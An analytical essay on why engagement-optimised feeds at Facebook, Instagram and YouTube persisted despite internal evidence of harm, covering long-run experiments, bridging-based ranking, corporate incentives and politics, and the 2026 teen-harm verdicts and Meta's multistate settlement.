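Pandora, a music streaming service, ran a larger experiment. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. More advertising reduced listening, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

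Facebook's experiment with notifications followed a similar course. Its data scientists sent one group only a few notifications, chosen for relevance, and ran the experiment for a year because they suspected that happier users would eventually use the app more. Their account, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), appears below with two cases that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The "quality terms" in the middle row are parts of the ranking formula that demote content such as clickbait and pages full of ads.

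| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Fewer visits | Full recovery, then a gain, after a year |
| Facebook uses fewer quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Recovered and rose relative to a holdout after three months |

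In all three cases, a launch test lasting a week or two would have favoured the worse product. Facebook was able to run longer comparisons, because its testing system keeps a holdout. Collis used this system for a nine-year study of advertising, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

The main drawback of long experiments is the time they take. Google's studies took about three months each, and there were so few that the engineers had only "extremely small data" to work with. They used the results to build a model that predicted the long-run effect of a change from short-run measures of advertisement quality, so they could apply the findings to everyday decisions. The model did not cover interface changes, whose effects proved much harder to predict. No company can run a long experiment on every combination of ranking weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are easier to get, but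 differences between users bias them.

These success stories are probably not a fair sample, because a company has more reason to publicize a case in which restraint eventually increased use than one in which use never recovered. A longer experiment also still measures use. In the numerical example above, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.8 increases use however long the experiment runs. A team judged on a six-month holdout can therefore do well by building a habit that users would rather not have.

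Newer work on notifications suggests that platforms still had easy improvements to make. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had begun to target people whose behaviour a notification would change, instead of those most likely to click. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a further reduction, achieved by making notifications more varied, along with higher engagement rates. Those rates are weaker evidence than the 2022 result, because a response rate can rise simply when a company stops sending messages that people ignore.

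### User controls

Controls such as "see less like this", blocking and muting let people state their considered preferences directly, but few people use them. On most platforms at the workshop, fewer than 10% of users used any control other than following an account. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the feature on, and 35% left it on when it was on by default.

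So when few people use a control, that doesn't show they are content with the default. But designers shouldn't assume they know what users want either, since about two thirds of people in the same test turned the like counts back on.

Sparse feedback is still useful if a model can generalize from it. Meta (2022) describes using "Show More" and "Show Less" responses on Facebook to infer the preferences of people who never press either button, by finding users with similar histories. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when staff added a model predicting dislikes to the ranking, the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%, and ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

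User controls are easy to abuse once they affect what other people see, because users can report or block material to suppress a rival or an opinion. Platforms respond by capping the weight of these signals and by giving users trust scores. Facebook had the same problem with a tool that demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, reports that the company applied the tool to groups but not to pages. Sources told the reporters that the policy team feared the effect on right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the integrity executive, gave another reason, that bad actors could reduce a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments. Whatever the company's motive, such an attack would take little effort and would be effective.

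### Approval across opposed groups

Another approach is to consider who approves of a post as well as how many people do. "Bridging-based" ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In a hypothetical case with two political camps of equal size, one post gets approval from 60% of the first camp and 5% of the second, and another gets 30% from both. The partisan post has the higher average approval, 32.5% to 30%, but the other post wins by 30% to 5% if the system scores each post by its lower figure. Real systems use more elaborate rules with the same aim.

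Facebook had evidence for this idea in 2020, when an internal study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, and that favouring them reduced engagement with bullying. Twitter used the idea in what became Community Notes, the user-written corrections attached to posts. The system scores notes higher when people on different sides rate them as helpful, and Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that these notes did better on both helpfulness and correcting false information.

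The best test on feeds is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which recruited 9,386 adults between July and October 2024 and compared the platforms' default ranking with five alternatives. One of these, "Diverse Approval", replaced posts about politics and social issues with posts on similar subjects that met a bridging test. Others scored the wording of posts for bridging qualities. The researchers report that polarization fell without a sacrifice of engagement, and that the effects on polarization, positive experiences and active time were statistically significant. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2020 experiments with chronological feeds and reshares, perhaps because these rankers chose posts for the purpose instead of just removing a feature. Like those experiments, the study can't show how publishers would respond if a platform adopted such a ranker for everybody.

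Campaigns and writers would surely adapt to bridging, which ranks posts by their appeal across opposing camps. If the ranking depends on who approves of a post, a campaign can set up accounts that pose as members of the other camp, and if it depends on wording, writers can rephrase the same attack in conciliatory language. Bridging can also go wrong when nobody cheats, because an accurate report that embarrasses one party may win little approval from its supporters, while a comforting myth may please everyone. The platform also has to decide which divisions matter, and a post could appeal to two camps by expressing their shared contempt for a third.

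### The tradeoff that remained

Clickbait, excessive advertising and needless notifications annoy users, who eventually use the product less. In such cases a better measure served both the company and its users, as when YouTube moved from views to watch time. The company mostly had to be willing to wait for the benefit. Its interests conflicted more with those of its users when people kept returning for posts they themselves considered harmful.

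Facebook tested an alternative measure in experiments it called "P(Bad for the World)", and staff posted the results internally in November 2020. The company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to judge posts bad if they had reached a very large audience. A team then trained a model to predict these answers and demoted posts in News Feed that it predicted users would judge bad. Roose and colleagues report that the first version reduced the visibility of objectionable content but also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. The team wrote in its summary that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

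The team tried again with a version that covered more posts but demoted them less. People saw more objectionable posts than under the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the new version.

The model of inconsistent preferences treats opening the app as a considered choice. If so, the lost sessions mean that users valued a feed containing posts they called bad for the world. That is possible, since people can enjoy a vicious political fight and still think the country would be better off without it. But users may also open the app as impulsively as they scroll, and then they were no worse off without some of the lost sessions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the company lost sessions it wanted by acting on its users' own judgement.

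Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that no News Feed change was ever made solely because of its effect on time spent. That is compatible with the team's summary, which shows only that the fall in sessions led them to look for another version. Looking for a version with fewer side effects is normal engineering practice, but the team found one partly by accepting more of the harm. Without published effect sizes, outsiders can't tell how much of the benefit remained.

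Abandoning engagement ranking altogether would have reduced how much people used the platforms. When Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was 3% lower after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiments, chronological feeds reduced average time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users who were kept on a chronological feed, in a holdout group begun in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Better measures could be added to the ranking formula, however, and some improved the feed without a lasting drop in use. Facebook could also use such measures to estimate the harm from popular content, but it still had to decide how many sessions it would give up to reduce that harm.

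## Why did finding the problem not lead to fixing it?

Facebook took about five months to choose a remedy when MSI reduced its number of daily users in India, but the first partial remedy took 16 to 18 months when staff reported that MSI rewarded outrage. Facebook could change its ranking in both cases, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Former staff, journalists and the company have offered other explanations, and several can be true at once.

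### Harm is harder to measure than engagement

A platform records every session automatically, but it often has to ask people whether they had a bad experience. In an invented A/B test of a change meant to reduce bullying, each group has a million users, who average 5 sessions with a standard deviation of 5. The change lowers sessions by 0.5%, or 0.025 per user. Chance alone produces some difference between the groups, and its typical size, the standard error, is

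$$5\sqrt{\frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0071$$

The fall is therefore about 3.5 standard errors. Analysts usually treat a change of more than about two standard errors as real, so they would almost certainly notice it.

The company also surveys 2,000 people in each group. The change cuts the share who experience bullying from 10% to 9%, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{2000} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{2000}} \approx 0.0093$$

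The 0.01 improvement is only about one standard error, so a survey of this size would detect it in about one test in five. Bullying has fallen by 10% and sessions by 0.5%, but the people deciding on the launch usually see a clear loss in sessions and no clear reduction in bullying.

Automatic records don't fully solve this, because the same action can mean opposite things. Bloomberg's 2021 article *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, based on the Haugen records, cites an internal example. A comment of "haha" may be a friendly response to a joke or may mock dubious medical advice, and Facebook's software could not distinguish the two.

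A company can overcome much of this problem by surveying more people, though. About 13,500 answers per group would give the survey an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Facebook had surveyed 69,000 people to set the MSI weights and 100,000 to look for an effect on wellbeing, so it could collect samples of that size when a question mattered to it. By April 2020, Facebook had also found in tests that reducing downstream MSI cut the spread of false content. Unequal measurement can explain why routine tests missed small improvements, but not why the company declined a fix whose benefit it had already measured.

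### What a change had to prove

Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for News Feed from 2016 to 2018, told MIT Technology Review that teams discarded a new model if its A/B test showed too large a fall in engagement, and otherwise released it (Hao, 2021, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*). The rule covered models that caught prohibited content as well as models that reordered posts. After a release, Gade's engineers got alerts every few days when likes or comments had fallen, and looked for the cause. Hao mentions no equivalent alert for a rise in misinformation.

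The rule put the burden of proof on safety work. Bloomberg describes an integrity team that faced high barriers to launching anything and had to explain any effect on growth. Changes meant to raise engagement were easier to launch. When an employee questioned the planned weight on emoji reactions, a colleague agreed it was "possible" that it would lead to more controversial posts, according to The Week, and Facebook went ahead. In April 2020, by contrast, Zuckerberg would accept a wider cut to downstream MSI only if it did not materially reduce MSI itself.

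Combined with weak measurement, such a rule can do a lot of damage without anyone knowingly approving a harmful change. Suppose each growth launch raises the share of users with bad experiences by a hundredth of its current level, so the first raises it from 10% to 10.1%. The survey above has almost no chance of detecting that increase, but after 50 launches the share is above 16%. A holdout group that received none of the launches would clearly reveal the rise, but not which launches caused it.

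Facebook had a process for considering side effects, which staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Rosen says it vetted new products before release, in response to valid criticism that technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses. If growth changes faced the same scrutiny as safety changes, the two were treated more equally than Gade's account suggests. But Horwitz and Seetharaman describe the process as a hurdle for integrity work, because every significant ranking change made for integrity reasons needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments as well as engineering managers. They report that it stopped a proposal to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. Neither they nor Rosen name a growth change that it stopped.

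The launch rule is the best-documented explanation, and it fits both the fast response in India and the slow response elsewhere. It does not explain why managers chose the rule and kept it.

### Pay, revenue and competition

The obvious answer is money. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertisers paying for its users' attention. Brian Boland, an executive who left that year, told CBS News that the company chose growth over reducing misinformation when the two conflicted (*Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*).

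Revenue also affected staff through their pay. According to Hao, reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance. A former AI researcher told her that his team had proposed to stop maximizing only engagement for users who seemed depressed, and that leaders hesitated. A Facebook spokesperson could not find documentation of that proposal. Haugen similarly said that a data scientist might abandon an improvement that would not show results within three or six months.

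Economists had analysed this problem long before News Feed existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure well. With two tasks, only the first of them measurable, and an employee who doesn't mind risky pay, the best bonus per unit of measured output is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

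Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The fraction is how much effort the employee takes from the second, unmeasured task for each extra unit on the first. If that fraction is 0.5 and $B_1$ is 1, the best bonus is 1 when the unmeasured task is worthless, 0.5 when the two tasks are equally valuable, and zero when the unmeasured task is worth twice as much. At zero, the employer pays only a salary and relies on employees to do some of both tasks willingly. This is how the model explains fixed wages in jobs where good measures of output exist.

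A company that valued safety highly but found it hard to measure should therefore have weakened its bonuses for engagement. According to Hao, Facebook still tied pay to engagement and growth in 2021. This suggests that its leaders either valued safety work less than they said or had not noticed how much the bonuses drew effort away from it.

Facebook's delay in changing the angry reaction's weight is hard to explain as a simple refusal to make repairs that cost it money. Setting the weight to zero turned out not to reduce activity, yet the company took at least nine months after its 2019 analysis to do it. A company pursuing only revenue would have had no reason to wait. Managers evidently expected a loss and acted on that expectation, which a short test could have corrected. Facebook also accepted less time on the site when it adopted MSI, and Rosen says the company made some changes against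 polarization "at the expense of revenues", though he gives no amounts. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the voting shares, so other shareholders could not have forced him to prioritize the next quarter's results.

A more forgiving version of the argument is that a platform that calms its feed alone may lose users to competitors, so every platform may wait for the others even if all of them would prefer a calmer market. Facebook had reason to worry about competition. According to an internal document from November 2020, quoted in an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in October 2021, young adults used Facebook far less than older people did, and the company acknowledged "tough competition" from TikTok and Snapchat. In a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri said his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant "as measured by time, and sharing", especially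 among teenagers, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

But the young adults in the 2020 document called Facebook "boring, misleading and negative", so a feed with less misinformation might have helped the company compete for them. The public accounts of Sparing Sharing and of the April 2020 meeting don't mention a rival either. Competition probably made managers more anxious about every engagement number, but it probably wasn't the reason they gave for any particular refusal.

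### Who found the problems and who decided

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also supports a second remedy, giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Facebook did this when it set up integrity teams. But these teams and the growth teams worked on the same feed, so one group's success could undo the other's, and the integrity teams did not control the launch decision.

Zuckerberg agreed to create the team in 2018 but at first gave it no additional staff, according to a former employee who spoke to Bloomberg. That year Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led much of its applied machine learning, to study how its algorithms affected society. After a meeting with Zuckerberg that September, Quiñonero's team concentrated on bias, meaning models that treat some groups of users unfairly. Hao reports that neither this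 team nor any other had a mandate to change content recommendations to limit misinformation.

A Facebook spokesperson told her that the work was spread among teams with expertise in their own parts of the platform. The leaked records partly support that reply, since News Feed staff proposed ranking changes and launched some of them, but they lacked authority. If the departments in the Eat Your Veggies process could not agree, Zuckerberg decided. After approving the diluted version of Sparing Sharing, he asked staff not to bring him something like that again, according to people briefed on the meeting. Those still doing the work lost their senior advocate when Chris Cox, the chief product officer, left several months after the News Feed reorganization of September 2018.

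In December 2020 Facebook broke up its civic-integrity team. According to Nieman Lab, former employees said management had grown tired of the team's criticism. One former member told TIME that the remaining teams had "significantly less power to implement change". The pattern may extend beyond feeds to Meta's virtual-reality products. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that he knew of no effective protections for young people in those products, although he and colleagues had tried to launch some based on research.

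Despite this separation, the people in charge knew about the problems. In November 2018, the month of the internal memo on outrage, Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts drew more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. At YouTube, the proposal to stop recommending borderline videos reached the policy chief. Staff who found problems could get managers to listen, but had little power to change the decision when managers disagreed.

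### How hard the repairs were

Zuckerberg proposed to deal with the pattern in his chart by training models to recognize borderline posts and showing those posts to fewer people. But a model that has learned to recognize Holocaust denial won't immediately recognize denial of the genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar, because it needs thousands or even millions of examples of each new kind of post. Users also learn to replace the words that trigger it. "It's never going to go to zero", Schroepfer told The New York Times in 2019, in an interview Hao quotes.

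The ranking system made the problem harder to fix, because the highest-scoring posts could stay near the top of the feed even after a demotion. An internal report from October 2019 found that this happened even with demotions as large as 90%, and raised the concern that the feed was becoming "an arms race". The phrase referred to Facebook's own teams, who wrote code that counteracted each other's, as well as to the difficulty of the problem.

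Creators' adaptation can explain why a fix stops working, but it doesn't explain as well why the first fix comes late. Some fixes also don't require recognizing bad posts. A platform can stop rewarding predicted reshares without judging whether any post is true. A publisher can't restore that reward by changing a few words, though it may learn to exploit whatever the new formula rewards.

The causes were also uncertain. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the MSI change might backfire. A month after the Capitol riot, Quiñonero told Hao that he did not know whether algorithms had changed the problem of lies and hate speech. The former AI researcher was much surer, saying that "study after study" by his team had confirmed that models maximizing engagement increased polarization, and that users became measurably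 more polarized over time. But following users over time doesn't show how they would have changed under a different ranking, and the later experiments with chronological feeds found no effect on dislike of the other party, so it was reasonable to be cautious about whether engagement ranking increased polarization.

Facebook did not apply the same caution when its own engagement metrics fell in 2017. It rebuilt its feed to reverse the decline, even though its teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined," according to a data scientist's 2020 memo.

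### Politics and disagreement about speech

Facebook's integrity staff found more accounts and publishers of this kind on the American far right than on the far left, so even a seemingly neutral measure such as demoting clickbait affected conservative posts more in total. Republican leaders were already accusing the company of bias, and in June 2018 they complained to its executives about the MSI change. Brad Parscale, who had run digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, later said that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos.

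These accusations made integrity proposals politically risky, and Joel Kaplan's policy team took that risk into account. A former researcher told Hao that the team had blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it reduced conservatives' reach more than liberals'. The detector had noticeably cut the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Quiñonero's team later took the opposite view, writing in its guidance that if one side posts more misinformation, a fair model should flag more of that side's posts.

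The choice between these definitions greatly affects how many false stories are caught. Suppose conservatives post 300 false stories and liberals post 100, and a detector catches 80% from each side, or 240 and 80. To make the numbers equal without adding false alarms, the company would have to let through 160 of the 240 conservative stories it caught, and the detector would then catch 40% of all false stories instead of 80%. The researcher said the modified medical model would have had "literally no impact". That would be close to true only if nearly all the posts the model caught before the change came from one side.

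Other records describe similar interventions. An internal document from December 2020, quoted by Bloomberg, says policy staff "commonly veto launches" that would significantly hurt politically sensitive actors. A memo from the same month says that in early 2020 Facebook removed the "repeat offender" label from popular conservative figures because its policy and public-relations teams feared a backlash. Facebook replied that it consulted many departments, including human rights, civil rights and safety, when it set its content rules. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team said the reported cases were individual instances that the press had mischaracterized.

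Some of the resistance was based on principle. Kaplan called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", and Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the Eat Your Veggies process, said the process addressed a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Zuckerberg said in an October 2019 speech that "you can't impose tolerance top-down". This is a good argument against punishing lawful opinions, but a weaker defense of the existing ranking, because the MSI weights were also a top-down decision about which conversations to promote. Employees drew the same distinction in a December 2019 document, arguing that free speech was a different issue from how Facebook's algorithms made posts go viral.

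Politics explains the fate of several American proposals better than revenue does, but it explains less about other countries. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had proposed Sparing Sharing, said such changes affected conservatives more in the United States but the opposite was true elsewhere. He left the company partly because executives focused so narrowly on the effect on American politics.

### The companies' defence

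In October 2021, Facebook denied that it had traded safety for profit. It said this claim misunderstood "where our own commercial interests lie", and that it had invested $13 billion and had more than 40,000 people working to keep users safe. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, said the company had never put engagement ahead of safety. Facebook also denied ignoring inconvenient research, and said critics used selected quotations to make complex questions seem to have only one right answer.

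The commercial argument is that people leave products that are bad for them, so a company that plans to last for decades has good reason to fix harmful ones. An employee had said much the same in the training video about MSI, and Zuckerberg told the public in 2018 that the change would be good for the business in the long run. YouTube's move from views to watch time and Facebook's cuts to notifications are examples of such fixes.

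Zuckerberg returned to this reasoning on 18 February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm children (Fortune, 2026). According to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, he testified that he had dropped team goals for time spent and that he assumed "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that could be true but he did not think it applied here.

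His answer shows that the defence works only for harms that users notice and dislike enough to leave. If users keep opening an app out of habit, or if the harm falls on other people, they may stay, and the company's interest in keeping them no longer protects anyone. Even when people do leave, a launch test is usually too short to show it. The spending figures show effort, but they mainly measure staff and money, and a company can hire many moderators without changing the ranking formula that creates their work.

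Joe Osborne, Facebook's spokesman, said the company rarely demoted posts for being several reshares from their source because doing so reduced harmless speech along with misinformation. In the later election experiment, people whose feeds had reshares removed knew less about the news, so this part of the company's defence deserves more weight. Haugen said instead that the company wouldn't give up reshares because they increased the amount of content in the system. Both drawbacks were real, and the public record doesn't show how much each influenced the company's decision.

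### What the leaks leave out

Most of the evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits and former employees, which reveal failures more often than problems that were quietly fixed. Facebook called Haugen's records a "curated selection out of millions of documents", and Rosen had made a similar complaint about the Journal's 2020 article.

Selection in which problems become public can badly distort the apparent rate of failure. Suppose a company finds 100 problems, fixes 80 promptly and neglects 20. If the public learns about 15 of the neglected problems and 4 of the fixed ones, it sees a failure rate of 79% when the true rate is 20%. Nobody outside Facebook can say how much this effect distorts the company's public record.

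The leaks may also favour some explanations over others. An integrity researcher's resignation letter of August 2020 complained that decision makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising work. People who leave angry write letters like that, while a manager who couldn't tell whether a fix would help may write nothing memorable. A former integrity worker said in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that some posts on Facebook's internal network were much more credible than others, but that the public versions hide the names and job titles that would help readers tell them apart.

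Boland said the documents matched his own experience, but he too had left over his concerns. Facebook's regular employee survey offers somewhat broader evidence. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist dismissed in 2020, recalled that the share of employees who thought Facebook made the world better fell from about 70% to about 50% during her roughly two years there. That suggests the doubts spread well beyond a few leakers, though the question did not ask about ranking and she gave the figures from memory.

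None of this invalidates the individual cases. The memo on Zuckerberg's conditions is just as informative about that decision whether the decision was typical or exceptional. But the record can't support an estimate of how often Facebook or YouTube fixed the problems they found.

### Unable or unwilling

A company is unable to fix a problem if it has no method that works, and unwilling if it has one but doesn't fully use it. Unwillingness need not mean bad faith, since a manager may think the fix would do more harm than the problem.

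| Problem | Could the company act at the time? | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in Afghanistan | Not quickly | Weak tools for local languages |
| New false claims, or old ones in new words | Only in part | Models learn from past examples |
| Influence of hyperactive users, 2017 | Yes | Objections from the policy chief; Zuckerberg cut the weighting by 80% |
| Downstream MSI beyond civic and health posts, 2020 | Yes | Zuckerberg's condition that MSI not suffer |
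| Weight on angry reactions, 2019–20 | Yes | Probably an expected loss of activity that did not occur |
| Borderline videos on YouTube, 2018 | Yes | No public explanation |

A company's earlier choices can leave it unable to fix a problem. A researcher estimated that Facebook caught less than 1% of the hate speech that users posted in Afghanistan, and no manager could have changed that in a week. But according to internal documents cited by ProMarket (2021), 87% of Facebook's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States, which had about 10% of its daily users. If Facebook divided its spending on hate speech similarly, it lacked the tools to act in Afghanistan partly because it had been unwilling to pay for them.

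Engineers at Facebook seem to have expected to build first and fix problems later. One wrote, in a document quoted by New America's *Meta's Missteps*, that "better engineering" meant "making something poorly, then coming back to fix it later". This can be efficient for ordinary software faults, since the people who come back usually want the product to work better. Ranking was different because the feature that caused the harm often also raised the numbers managers used to judge the product.

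YouTube is the hardest case to explain. It limited supremacist videos in 2017, so technical inability is unlikely to be the full explanation, but medical hoaxes and conspiracy films may have been harder to classify than supremacist channels. No public document records why management waited.

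## What did courts and regulators make the platforms change?

The binding changes of 2026 came from lawsuits about teenagers. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the American states that sued Meta relied heavily on its internal research and messages. They obtained these through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. Four pieces of research from 2019 to 2021 have been central to the argument over what Meta knew.

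### What Instagram's staff measured

In 2019 Instagram researchers wrote on a slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In a more precise version of the finding on a March 2020 slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The Wall Street Journal published both in September 2021, using records Frances Haugen had copied.

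Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, objected that the 32% was a share of girls who already had body image problems. If half of all girls had such problems, the finding would apply to 16% of girls. She added that on the other 11 problems researchers asked about, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, affected girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Some of the work relied on only 40 teenagers. These are good objections to the headline figure, but body image was still the one problem that girls said Instagram made worse. Teenagers' opinions about what causes their feelings can't establish that it did.

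Instagram also ran an experiment, called Project Daisy, that hid like counts from some users. Teenagers had told the company in focus groups that the counts made them anxious. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that the test had not changed overall measures of wellbeing. The states later alleged that it had reduced negative social comparison, or feeling worse after comparing oneself with others. Both could be true, since product changes rarely affected Facebook's broad wellbeing measures. In May 2021 the company began letting people hide the counts, after staff had argued that press and parents would see the launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

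In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to study what happens when people stop using its apps. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in a court filing that became public in November 2025. Meta halted the project and said internally that negative press coverage of Facebook had influenced the answers. Its spokesman Andy Stone later said the method was flawed. That concern is reasonable, because participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. But Meta could have run a better study, and at least one of its researchers believed the results showed a causal effect on social comparison.

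The last piece of evidence came from Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to work on Instagram as a consultant in 2019. He drew on a survey in which about 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days. Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about the survey on 5 October 2021.

Meta's public safety reports relied on another measure, prevalence, which is the share of all content views that go to posts breaking a given rule. Stone said that prevalence and surveys measure two different things and that the company acted on both. He was right that they differ, and the difference can be very large. Suppose that one view in 2,000 breaks the rules and a teenager sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. If the violations are spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is

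$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{1400} \approx 0.50$$

With a prevalence of 0.05%, half of all teenagers could still see a violation every week. A survey also picks up experiences that prevalence misses, such as unwelcome messages from strangers that break no rule. Parents who saw only the prevalence figure would greatly underestimate how often teenagers had bad experiences.

### The verdicts of 2026

Section 230, a federal law, gives online platforms some protection from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs sued over the design of the products and what the companies had told the public. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically block claims about design, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

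New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms, and a jury's verdict cost the company $375 million. In August a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce harms to young people. Some accounts refer to the $942 million total as a "nearly $1 billion" judgment.

The Los Angeles case was about one young woman. In March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30% to YouTube ($1.8 million). The trial judge upheld the verdict in June. This was the trial in which Zuckerberg testified about time spent.

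These sums are tiny for either company, and a damages award does not require a company to redesign its product. The threat came from the thousands of similar claims that were pending, since 1,000 verdicts of the same size would cost $6 billion. The companies have since avoided further verdicts in the Los Angeles test cases. The next two cases brought by teenagers ended in settlements or withdrawals, and every company settled a school district's case, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit*. In late October, Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial, leaving Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

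In October a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty, far more than any other sum in these cases. Jurors had decided that Meta deceived Facebook users about how it protected their data and dealt with hateful posts, The Korea Times reports. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty is for what Meta told people about its products, so it may not affect how the feed ranks posts even if it is upheld.

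### The states' settlement

State attorneys general began a joint investigation of Instagram in 2021 and sued Meta in 2023. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought the first of these cases to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. About two dozen other states joined their claim that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without parental consent, Daily Journal reports. Béjar testified in the first week. The trial was expected to last through October, but Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. The federal judge approved the agreement for 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Other states, including Massachusetts, still had to seek approval in their own courts.

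Reports value the settlement at about $17 billion without Texas or about $18 billion with it. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion for Texas, which announced its own agreement. Meta (2026) and *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, both include Texas in their totals of about $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico are the only states missing from Meta's list.

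Meta must pay $12.7 billion, about 70% of the total, in annual instalments over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on its competitors. By Meta's account, the conditions require YouTube and TikTok to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each to pay the states a matching $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's conditional money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If both companies agreed, the states would collect up to $15.9 billion more, a third of it from Meta.

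*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also lists Snap among the companies that must accept equivalent duties. A competitor can meet the condition through its own settlement, a law that binds it, or verified voluntary compliance. A new app could undo the condition if it attracted at least five million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months. The settlement also requires any state that gives a competitor better terms for comparable claims to offer Meta the same terms.

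These clauses make the argument about competition part of a contract. Meta said that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another, and it publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to join. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned critic, agreed that one company acting voluntarily was not enough, but asked "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

Meta's strictest commitments cover time, and they tighten if competitors join:

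| Rule for users under 18 | Under the agreement now | If competitors join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on each app |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of these commitments | Five years | Ten years |

Both rules are defaults that only a parent can lift, and neither covers direct messages. The stricter daily limit would halve the time available to a teenager who uses only Instagram, but it would not affect one who divides two hours equally between the apps.

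Most other terms last ten years. Meta must mute most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours (8 a.m. to 3 p.m.). It must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes of total use in a day. It must block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

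California describes the rule on like counts as a ban on showing them to minors, while Meta says it will hide them "by default". If teenagers can reverse the setting, the rule may have only a modest effect, since most people in Meta's earlier test turned the counts back on.

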